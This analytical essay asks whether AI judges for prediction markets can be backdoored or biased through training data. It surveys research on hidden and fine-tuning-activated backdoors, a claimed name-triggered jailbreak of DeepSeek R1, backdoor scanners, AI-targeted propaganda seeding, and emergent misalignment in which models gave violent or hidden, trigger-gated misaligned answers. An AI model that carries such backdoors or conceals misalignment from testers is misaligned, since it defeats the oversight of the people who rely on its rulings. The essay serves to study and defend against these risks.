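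Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some simple kinds of model, a backdoor can be hidden even from someone who has the weights and all the training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure starts from. These proofs cover classifiers, not language models, but *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that Draguns and colleagues have since built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

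If someone at the developer held such a key to the election judge, premise 4 would fail completely. The key-holder could wait for the contract, bet on either candidate and then make a tiny change to one of the reports. An early cutoff gives no protection against this, because the attacker needs no foresight. The only dates that matter are when that person had access to the weights. Judge Newsom's worry about an AI company that is party to a lawsuit is a concern of this kind, and his remedy of asking several companies' models addresses it better than a cutoff date does.

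Attackers who can only publish text are much weaker. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably leave traces, and Kaneko proves a related limit. A poisoned model has to learn from examples which inputs count as triggers, so a defender who has the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training procedure. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would also have been too hard for the model.

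Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on the number in one position, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both sides did no better than guessing. The proof covers only poison that conveys the rule through the labels on its examples. It also assumes that the defender has examples of triggers, which a market may not have until after the first attack.

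### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

The trigger can be fine-tuning rather than text. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) made models that behaved normally until somebody fine-tuned them on harmless data. To do this, they repeatedly simulated a short round of fine-tuning and adjusted the weights so that the bad behaviour would appear only afterwards. They didn't need to know what data the user would choose.

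One model, meant to mention a fast-food brand in unrelated answers, did so in 0.3% of them before fine-tuning and 65.3% after a user fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. Another model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on the same kind of data and 94.7% afterwards, compared with 24.2% for a clean model after the same fine-tuning. A third attack made models refuse at most 25% of harmless requests. The attacks often failed when the user's data taught the opposite behaviour.

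In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, the attack's success depended heavily on how the user fine-tuned the model, although they call the attack robust. After fine-tuning on medical data, one model gave the brand name in 43.6% of answers under the standard settings, 8.8% with a popular method that trains only a small set of added weights, and 0.4% with a different optimiser, the routine that adjusts the weights. They tested models of up to 3 billion parameters, and *All-in-One* (2026) reports a similar effect in an 8-billion-parameter model, even though its attack was not designed for fine-tuning. Training on encyclopedia text set off the backdoor in 93% of tests within 100 steps, while training on programming exercises hardly set it off.

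A market that fine-tunes its own judge should therefore repeat its safety tests on the fine-tuned version, even if the original passed them. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the bad behaviour emerged within a few hundred training steps, so testing during fine-tuning can catch it early. They also suggest adding random noise to the weights, which can reveal the behaviour with less computation. This attack requires control of the weights before release, which a stranger who uploads a model to a sharing site has, but someone who only publishes web pages doesn't.

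| Backdoor | Who could plant it | Use | Trigger occasion | Payload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String that causes gibberish | Anyone whose pages reach the training data | Open | Attacker chooses it later | Fixed at planting |
| Command in Hu and colleagues' agents | Anyone whose pages reach the training data | Open, if the model can run commands | Attacker chooses it, or the victim's own work supplies it | Attacker can rewrite the script |
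| Signature check of Goldwasser and colleagues | Whoever trains the model | Any decision the model makes | Key-holder chooses it later | Any output |
| Fine-tuning backdoor of Gloaguen and colleagues | Whoever controls the weights before release | Open | When a user fine-tunes the model | Fixed at planting |

### The DeepSeek case

Researchers created all of these backdoors. The best-known claim of a generic backdoor in a commercial model concerns R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that R1, without web access, dropped its safety rules in response to a short request that named Pliny. Pliny is the pseudonym of a person who had earlier posted jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper's explanation is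 that DeepSeek trained R1 on those pages and that the name had become a trigger.

If that is right, text that somebody posted about older models gave users a way to jailbreak a later one. Users could have chosen when to use the jailbreak and what to use it for, since a jailbreak helps with many kinds of forbidden request.

The evidence is weak. Pliny wrote the jailbreaks and co-wrote the report, and 0DIN, the company that published it, sells a security scanner. Neither author had access to DeepSeek's training data. They also report no control test, such as making the same request with another person's name, or to a model that finished training before the pages existed. R1 might have complied with a similar request about anybody. It might also have known Pliny's reputation from news stories and social media, without having learned any jailbreaks from GitHub.

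People can easily mistake how a jailbreak reached a model, as a similar case shows. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny broke the safeguards of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with text posted online months earlier, and some observers attributed this to poisoned training data. Pliny said the model had found the text with its search tool. R1 had no web access in the earlier case, which rules out search, but that doesn't show that the jailbreaks were in its training data, let alone that they caused the behaviour. The R1 case is at most a plausible example of what the experiments have shown more carefully.

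### What the attacker still has to arrange

A planted backdoor is useless if the market uses a different model. But the attacker can wait until the contract names a model, test the trigger on it privately, and buy shares only if it works. An attacker who tries to poison a model for one contract in advance can't do this. Choosing the judge model at random after betting closes would remove most of this advantage.

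The attacker must also get the trigger string into one of the sources that the contract lists and keep it there until the judge model reads it. A market can make this harder by passing on only the text of each article, without comments or hidden characters, or by having a second model paraphrase the evidence. A rare string is also easy to screen out, because honest authors almost never write it.

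Screening is less useful against other triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, none of which had to look suspicious alone. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input set off the backdoor, so there was no string to remove. The attack still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned for an unrelated task. An ordinary word or name would also pass any filter, and the attacker wouldn't have to place it if honest reporters were certain to use it. However, other people would also set off an ordinary trigger. If the name of the electoral commission made the judge write gibberish, the first trader to test the contract would notice.

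### Looking for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

The market could also examine the model before naming it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It works as follows:

1. The scanner prompts the model with the formatting markers of a chat and nothing else, which leads a backdoored model to repeat fragments of its training data. Fragments of the poison, often including the trigger, tend to come out more than clean text does.
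2. The scanner cuts these fragments into short strings.
3. It puts each string into ordinary prompts and measures whether the model concentrates on that string and whether its output becomes unusually predictable.
4. It ranks the strings by how much they behave like triggers.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

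Microsoft warns that the scanner needs access to the model's weights, works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and is not "a silver bullet". It may be poorly suited to a gibberish backdoor, which makes a model's output less predictable. It also relies on the poison appearing in text the model generates freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method found prompts about Harry Potter that would not have activated the backdoor. Those prompts would show an investigator where to look, but the investigator would still have to find the trigger.

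Hughes and colleagues tested an easier case for defenders, using roughly 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The defender had the weights and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but didn't know the trigger. Automated searches for an input that would produce the behaviour found general-purpose jailbreaks, but never the planted trigger. The researchers did better with a cruder method, inserting about 24,000 words and word pieces one at a time and ranking them by how often the behaviour followed. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

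But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A market could test every common word this way, but even an alphabet of only 30 characters allows about 590 trillion ten-character strings. The hardest backdoor to find had no trigger word. It made models negative about one famous person in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. Like Wan and colleagues' James Bond attack, this attack is targeted, and a market could at least test the names in its own contract. Hughes and colleagues conclude that "no method reliably surfaces every backdoor".

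Some planted backdoors left other signs. Many of the *ToxScreen* models became easier to jailbreak, and some of their scores on a test of truthfulness changed by up to ten points. Hu and colleagues' agents showed no such damage in testing. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found that detectors did much worse when attackers trained on the poison either more or less intensively than in the usual benchmarks. A high detection rate on laboratory backdoors may therefore be a poor guide to whether detectors would catch one planted through the web.

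A judge that answers only yes or no is easier to check for a backdoor, because the defender knows every possible output. *CSO-LLM* (2026) develops a detector for models that choose from a fixed set of one-word answers. The detector needs neither training data nor a clean model for comparison. One difficulty is that it has to set aside words that push the answer in one direction for good reasons, such as "landslide" in the election case, which should make a yes more likely.

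A backdoor may be easier to detect while it is active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that behaved badly when the prompt gave a certain year. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on examples that contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. In more than 99% of comparisons between a triggered input and an ordinary one, the triggered input received the higher score. Researchers had planted these backdoors deliberately, and a slight lean towards one candidate might produce a much fainter signal. But a market with an open-weight judge could run such a probe on the evidence in the actual dispute and send the case to a human panel if the score was unusual, even if nobody had found the trigger.

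## Can influence campaigns reach models that have not been trained yet?

Repetition can bias a model even if nobody designs a backdoor. A government that spends years telling the world that its elections are clean is probably not thinking about prediction markets, but if a model learns that account, the government may influence every later ruling on its elections. Premise 4 (poison that someone planted without this use in mind has little value for it) would then be false for many of the contracts that people most want to bet on.

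A seeding campaign is a sustained effort to publish text so that AI models will learn it or retrieve it. News reports about these campaigns often don't distinguish between what the campaigners intended, whether their text reached any training data, and whether it changed models' answers. The intent is well documented, but there is less evidence that the text reached training data. The best evidence of an effect through training concerns state media that was not written for AI models. Most of the well-known cases involve chatbots that searched the web, so a training cutoff is irrelevant to them.

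### The Pravda network and the chatbots

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that translate and republish articles from pro-Kremlin sources. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. When NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about false claims from the network, they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. According to Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*, one claim that NewsGuard traced to these sites was that President Zelensky had stolen military aid to enrich himself.

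NewsGuard argued that the network was "grooming" language models by publishing falsehoods in the hope that they would end up in training data or in the search results that chatbots read. The 33% figure doesn't distinguish between falsehoods that models learned in training and those they found through search.

A second audit found a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025) put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, four times each from Manchester and from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

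Alyukov and colleagues blame NewsGuard's design for much of the difference. They object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters, did not publish all its prompts or its rules for scoring answers, and counted some answers as failures even though they labelled the claim as disinformation. Their own list contained five of NewsGuard's prompts, five equally narrow ones that they matched to Pravda stories, and three about falsehoods that the mainstream press had widely debunked.

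The three easier prompts can't account for much of the gap. Even if none of them produced a false answer, the rate on the other ten would be 21 out of 320, or 6.6%. The rest must come from the scoring, the choice of chatbots, or changes to the chatbots in the weeks between the audits. Nobody outside NewsGuard can say how much each contributed without the company's full records.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable sources that a single source with a stake in the subject can dominate the answers. Nearly all 34 citations came in response to narrow prompts, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, chatbots would have cited it in response to all kinds of questions.

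This seems right about the citations, but it is less comforting for a market than for an ordinary reader, because a contract about a little-known electoral commission might well fall into a data void. Whoever publishes on a neglected subject fills the void, whether they meant to or not. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates everything, whether or not the Western press has covered it. In October 2026, Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* reported that two models repeated contested or false claims in about seven in ten answers to questions about neglected subjects, again after searching the web.

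Neither chatbot audit measured what the models had learned. A cited page is evidence that the chatbot retrieved it while answering. Alyukov and colleagues found 21 false answers, 17 of which did not rely on a Pravda link. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, even though nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The 17 answers could have come from the models' weights, other websites or guesswork. The researchers think guesswork is unlikely, partly because several chatbots gave false answers to the same prompts.

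### From a web page to the weights

A page has to get through several stages before it can affect a model's answers without a search:

1. A crawler, a program that copies web pages, has to find the page and copy its text.
2. The text has to survive the developer's filters, which remove duplicates and pages that look worthless.
3. The developer has to include it in the final training set, and the model has to learn something from it.
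4. What the model learned has to outlast post-training.

*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), follows several propaganda operations through the earlier stages. The researchers searched Common Crawl for pages from each operation. They then tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight Meta model without post-training, by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the rest word for word. A match would suggest that the model had trained on that text.

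| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model complete it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English-language Pravda site | 37 articles by November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | Too recent to test, since the model's cutoff is December 2023 |
| January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about US "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Main site of Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No |
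| Websites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Many pages, but those that the researchers checked contained no article text | No |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Yes, with their text | Yes, including one about a Chinese state television documentary |

Glassbridge lost its articles at the first stage because a web designer chose to load their text with a script that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. Pravda's English site offers crawlers a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes them easy to collect, but it has been adding pages much faster than Common Crawl has been copying them. Doppelgänger got thousands of pages into the archive, but the researchers found no sign that Llama had learned them. Meta may have filtered them out. DFRLab concludes that the success of these efforts varies greatly, often by chance.

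The RT article is the audit's strongest sign of learning, and it is only one article. A model that can recite a text has very probably trained on it, but the text may have come from somewhere other than those 17 copies. A model might also complete RT's story when given its first line and still tell a user who asks about biolabs that the story is false. The researchers didn't test this, and they couldn't test whether any model had learned from Pravda, the network in the audit's title.

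DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but those documents made models write gibberish after a trigger, which is much simpler to teach than an opinion about Ukraine. Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl alone has 2.16 billion pages, so 40,000 pages would be less than 0.002% of it.

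The articles could do harm despite their small share. If articles average 500 tokens, 40,000 of them would total 20 million tokens, about forty times the amount that shifted a small model's preference between two companies by 11 points in the experiments on planted opinions. But Pravda's articles are spread over many subjects, and most of that shift disappeared when the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. The prediction could be right, especially for developers who filter lightly, but the audit doesn't establish it.

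According to the audit, Common Crawl had only 37 articles from the English Pravda site in November 2024, so the chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested five months later had had little chance to learn from the site through that archive. The low figure in those tests is therefore no evidence that later models will resist the site's content.

Developers who want to keep propaganda out have to look for it specifically. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the training data. The model's developers know of no earlier model whose makers did the same. They cite lists of Kremlin-controlled sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. They also filter Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law punishes some opinions, such as public support for gay rights, so what remains online in Russian gives mostly the state's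 view. Censorship like this can bias a training set even if nobody plants a page, and a search for planted pages wouldn't find that bias.

### State media written for people

The most thorough evidence about weights comes from China, where the government has controlled the press since long before language models existed. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six studies, five of them on China. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the ideas of Xi Jinping.

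They compared these with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training set whose makers had already cleaned the text and removed duplicates. About 3.1 million, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with the state's text, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would have kept most of the copied text.

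Commercial models appear to have trained on similar material. Waight and colleagues gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases distinctive of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model that had seen relatively little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news about the same topics from the same dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. They then gave each version standard post-training in English. Finally, they asked 144 questions about China and measured how often each version's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. A rate of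 50% would mean no change.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on web pages still described China as an autocracy, while the version trained on scripted news described it as a democracy, not an autocracy.

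This is direct evidence about weights, and it comes closer to a real seeding campaign than the experiments with printers and aircraft makers, because the text is real propaganda on a political subject. It is an imperfect guide to commercial models, because the scripted articles came at the end of pretraining instead of being scattered through trillions of other tokens, and because the post-training was in English, which may have left the model's answers in Chinese largely untouched. The 80% figure counts how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

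The remaining studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, with both answers translated into one language. They picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions and was stronger in larger models. With another model as the judge, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus.

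The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. Where the press is less free, the models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than their answers in English. One of the researchers, Solomon Messing, later repeated the main tests on 2026 models. The correlation with press freedom was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and the newer models completed far more of the state-media phrases than the older ones.

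Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of these results has other possible explanations. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government for reasons unrelated to state media, and nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. But the influence of state media on the models would explain the results of all six studies, and I would struggle to find another explanation that does.

 

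The Chinese state scripted those articles for newspaper readers, and Waight and colleagues consider its influence on models unintentional so far. This influence is a clear counterexample to premise 4, at least for politics. If the election judge had to rule on a country with a controlled press, years of favourable coverage could have biased it before anyone thought of the contract.

How much such a bias would affect a ruling is unknown, because the researchers asked open questions about leaders and institutions and gave the models no evidence to weigh. As an easy precaution, a market could put the dispute to the judge in both English and the country's own language, and send it to a human panel if the answers differ. Matching answers would not rule out bias, since the extra training on state media also affected answers in English.

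### Sites written for machines

Some publishers now openly write for AI models. Clock Tower X, the firm of former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale, has a $46.5 million contract with the Israeli government. According to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), the firm promised in its initial agreement to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Most of the sites have only a few hundred visitors a month.

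Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the team created nine websites to suit the way AI platforms select information, then built an imitation AI platform to test whether it would draw on the sites. In the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, Parscale defends the project as a way to get accurate information into search and AI systems.

The intent is therefore beyond dispute, and some of the text has reached an archive that developers use. Common Crawl captured the network's pages 912 times between January and June 2026, according to Antipov's *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (2026), an article on a Russian security news site. In some tests, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini cited the sites. Based on Drop Site's investigation, Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026)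 says that chatbots trained on them. Citations and archive captures can't show that, because a chatbot with a search tool can cite a page that its model never trained on, and a developer's filters may remove an archived page before training.

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like an American think tank, published more than 100 reports within weeks of its launch in August 2026. A notice on its pages discloses that Piro, an American marketing firm, distributes the reports on behalf of the Israeli government's advertising agency. Many of the titles are questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as "What Caused the Displacement of Palestinians in 1948?" 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found $1 million in invoices and a file called llms.txt, which makes the site easier for language models to read.

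Responsible Statecraft points out that Piro advertises content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", so the intent to influence AI is fairly clear here too. Piro's agreement with its client doesn't mention influencing AI, however, and Piro co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the aim was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record. Antipov reports no evidence that any model has trained on Hanover's reports. ChatGPT found several of them when it searched the web, and warned about the dispute over the site's origin and funding.

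These reports would be hard to filter by content because they have footnotes and tables, they cite real sources, and some contradict the Israeli government's own positions. Hanover Institute's *We Measured the Same Antisemitic Conspiracy in Search and in the Feed* (2026), which Piro filed with the US Justice Department, compares how search results and an online community treat a conspiracy theory, a reasonable subject to study. A developer could easily exclude the whole site by name, because its sponsor is publicly known. Copies and quotations on other sites would be harder to find, as the scattered copies of Chinese state media were.

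A second think-tank site is only tentatively relevant here. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a group of ChatGPT users, very probably in Russia, who promoted the "International Burke Institute". The institute's website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that portrayed Russia favorably. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, some credited to the wrong author.

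The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts, and OpenAI doesn't claim that they built the site for AI models. But *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that, according to Meta, they tried to place fabricated research papers on genuine academic hosting sites. Papers on a respected site might pass a developer's filters more easily than posts from an unknown one. Nobody has reported finding the institute's text in training data or measured any effect on a model.

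### Campaigns that began before the cutoff

An early training cutoff can prevent an influence campaign from affecting a model's weights only if the campaign started after the cutoff. The date of the deployment decision makes no difference, because campaigners don't wait for that decision before they start.

| Material | Began | Written for AI models? | Where it has turned up | Effect on answers |
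| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese state media | Long before language models | No | An open training set and, very probably, commercial ones | More favourable answers, through the weights |
| Pravda's English site | 2023 | Probably, though researchers disagree | Common Crawl, mostly after November 2024 | Chatbots cite it and occasionally repeat its claims, through retrieval |
| International Burke Institute | February 2025 | Unknown | No reports from training data | None measured |
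| Clock Tower X sites | October 2025 | Yes | Common Crawl, in 2026 | Chatbots cite them, through retrieval |
| Hanover Institute | August 2026 | Very probably | No evidence from training data | ChatGPT found it, through retrieval |

The election judge's training cutoff of 30 June 2025 comes before Clock Tower X and Hanover started publishing, so neither should have affected its pretraining. Pravda had a two-year head start. A market operator worried about Pravda could choose a model with a cutoff in the autumn of 2024, when Common Crawl had almost none of the English site's articles. No modern language model predates Chinese state media, so choosing an earlier cutoff would not avoid it.

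Besides being less capable, an older model misses corrections made after its cutoff, as with the false Wikipedia edits. DFRLab points out that an operator can block a propaganda site from a chatbot's searches on the day somebody exposes it, but can't remove what the model has already learned from it without expensive retraining. The people running the market could include the correction in the evidence for the dispute, if they knew that the judge needed it.

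Training separate models on text from different periods is also a weaker defence against a long campaign, because a ministry that has published the same account for ten years would have text in every period.

The losing trader in the election example couldn't have organised any of this alone, but could have profited from it by noticing the judge's bias before other traders did. Hall expects traders to price in a judge's tendencies. They can do that only for a bias that their tests reveal, and the price would then reflect the judge's bias as well as the election.

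## Can a bias stay unseen until a new situation arises?

Traders can allow for a judge's bias only if somebody has noticed it, and testers can miss a bias that affects only a kind of dispute they never tried. Such a latent bias needs no trigger string. An attacker may have planted it, or training may have produced it by accident, and it may have no visible effect for years, until it decides who gets paid in some dispute. If such biases are common and broad, premise 4 (poison planted without this use in mind is of little value for it) is doubtful even without backdoors.

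### How an old leaning reaches a new dispute

A model's weights turn any text into predictions, including text about people and events that did not exist during training. The model doesn't keep a list of disputes with an answer to each. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein explain in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that a model first converts words into vectors (lists of numbers that work like coordinates), and that similar words tend to lie close together. For example, "London" is nearer to "Berlin" than to "umbrella".

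An electoral commission founded in 2026 would be new to the election judge, but the model's training data would include a great deal about other electoral commissions, presidents seeking another term, foreign observers and state broadcasters. It would also include accounts of results that one side "declared" and the other "alleged" to be false. If most of that text presented official results as true, the model may tend to do the same for an election held after its cutoff.

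A simple model shows why ordinary tests could miss this. Suppose the judge scores the evidence for the commission's candidate as s, adds a fixed bonus b because the commission supports that candidate, and rules for the candidate with probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + b))

With an invented bonus of 0.8, the chances of a ruling for the commission's candidate are:

| Evidence | No bonus | Bonus of 0.8 |
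| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly for the candidate (s = 3) | 95% | 98% |
| Evenly split (s = 0) | 50% | 69% |
| Strongly against the candidate (s = −3) | 5% | 10% |

Clear cases make good test questions because everyone agrees on the answer, but they barely show this bias. A tester who used only clear cases, half of them favouring each side, would see the bonus lower accuracy from 95.3% to 93.9%, which is easy to mistake for noise. In the evenly split case, the same bonus moves the outcome by 19 points.

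### Narrow lessons with wide effects

The experiment that planted preferences between printer brands left open whether such a preference would carry over to a subject the poison never mentioned. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of training can spread well beyond the subject of the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security hole the answer didn't mention. They asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as violent or anti-human ones, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

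Control models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did those trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. So the security holes alone can't have caused the change. It seems to have depended on the assistant harming a user who trusted it.

In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a marker appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions about half the time with the marker and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so a tester who didn't know the marker would have passed the model.

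Later work has found the effect less dependable. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein produced it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, and the effect was concentrated at the largest sizes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow training did cause misalignment, but that the result was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples had appeared to cure a model almost at once. The measurements are also unreliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the score for the same answers shifted substantially with the choice of judge or threshold. Its own benchmark pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one to separate misalignment from other effects of fine-tuning.

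Researchers still disagree about why a narrow lesson spreads. One idea is that it strengthens a persona the model had already learned to imitate. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) offers some support for a common mechanism. It ranked the attention heads (the components that pass information between words) in several fine-tuned models by their link to misaligned answers. Three of the five highest-ranked positions were the same in every model.

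Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training damaged alignment more on some questions than on others. A model's internal activity on a question before the training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. So where the bias appears depends partly on what the model had already learned, and whoever designs the training doesn't fully control where the bias spreads. This makes narrow training a poor way to target one contract, but it doesn't stop anyone from finding out later where the bias ended up.

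Safety training can also make such a bias harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues that tested three remedies developers use in production. After each remedy, the misalignment appeared only with contextual triggers, some of which were harmless prompts. The remedies also made it less frequent when those triggers were present, but a test without them would have made the models look better aligned than they were.

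Most of these results come from fine-tuning, not web poisoning. Betley and colleagues chose every example in their fine-tuning set, whereas someone who publishes web pages has to influence the model despite trillions of other words and the developer's later post-training. Misaligned answers are also much easier to notice than a slight preference for official election results. The experiments still show that the subjects in the training data are a poor guide to which behaviours the training changed.

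### A fondness for owls

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, passed a trait from one model to another through data with no visible connection to it. They told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything besides numbers in the required format. Then they fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

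They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The students gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step toward imitating the teacher's output, on any subject, can't move the student away from the teacher's other behaviour, and will generally move it closer. The numbers therefore affect only a model whose weights are already close to the teacher's, and they contain no hidden message that a reader could decode.

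A developer who trains a new model on an older one's text, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, could therefore pass on a bias through text that any reviewer would approve, if the two models share a base. For example, a filter that looks for opinions about elections would not flag a list of numbers. Outsiders seldom know which models share a base, and *Phantom Transfer*, the poisoning attack that worked across several models, suggests that using a different base is not a complete defence. But Cloud and colleagues, too, used fine-tuning, and they trained their student models only on the teacher's output.

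### Close questions of meaning

Legal scholars have found that small details can change a model's answer to a close question. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) asked Ministral-8B, a small open model from Mistral, Judge Newsom's question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. The model answered that it can be. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model answered that it typically is not. The researchers were red-teaming the model by searching for neutral-looking wordings that would change its answer.

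Waldon and colleagues did the same with "physically restrained", a phrase from another of Newsom's cases, which concerned a sentence for armed robbery. The original question produced a definition based on physical force or confinement. When they asked what "kinds of meanings" the phrase has, the model's answer included feeling held back emotionally. They ran each question once, with the randomness fixed, and present the result as a proof of concept. The result concerns prompting and doesn't show that anyone had trained a bias into the model.

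Grimmelman and colleagues used more runs, asking the trampoline questions 1,000 times to a version of GPT-3.5. With Newsom's wording, it answered "yes" twice as often as "no". When the conversation opened with "whats landscaping mean?" instead, it answered "no" six times as often as "yes".

They also returned to a case from *Generative Interpretation*, in which a wife filed for divorce, withdrew the filing and filed again years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing marked the end of the marriage under the prenuptial agreement. The OpenAI model that Arbel and Hoffman had used favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1, but a later version favoured the first by more than 2 to 1. When the researchers made the question multiple-choice, most versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 favoured option A, whichever answer it contained.

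These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be more consistent. The experiments are still relevant because they show that the order of two options can be enough to change a model's answer when the choice is close, so a bias from training might be enough too.

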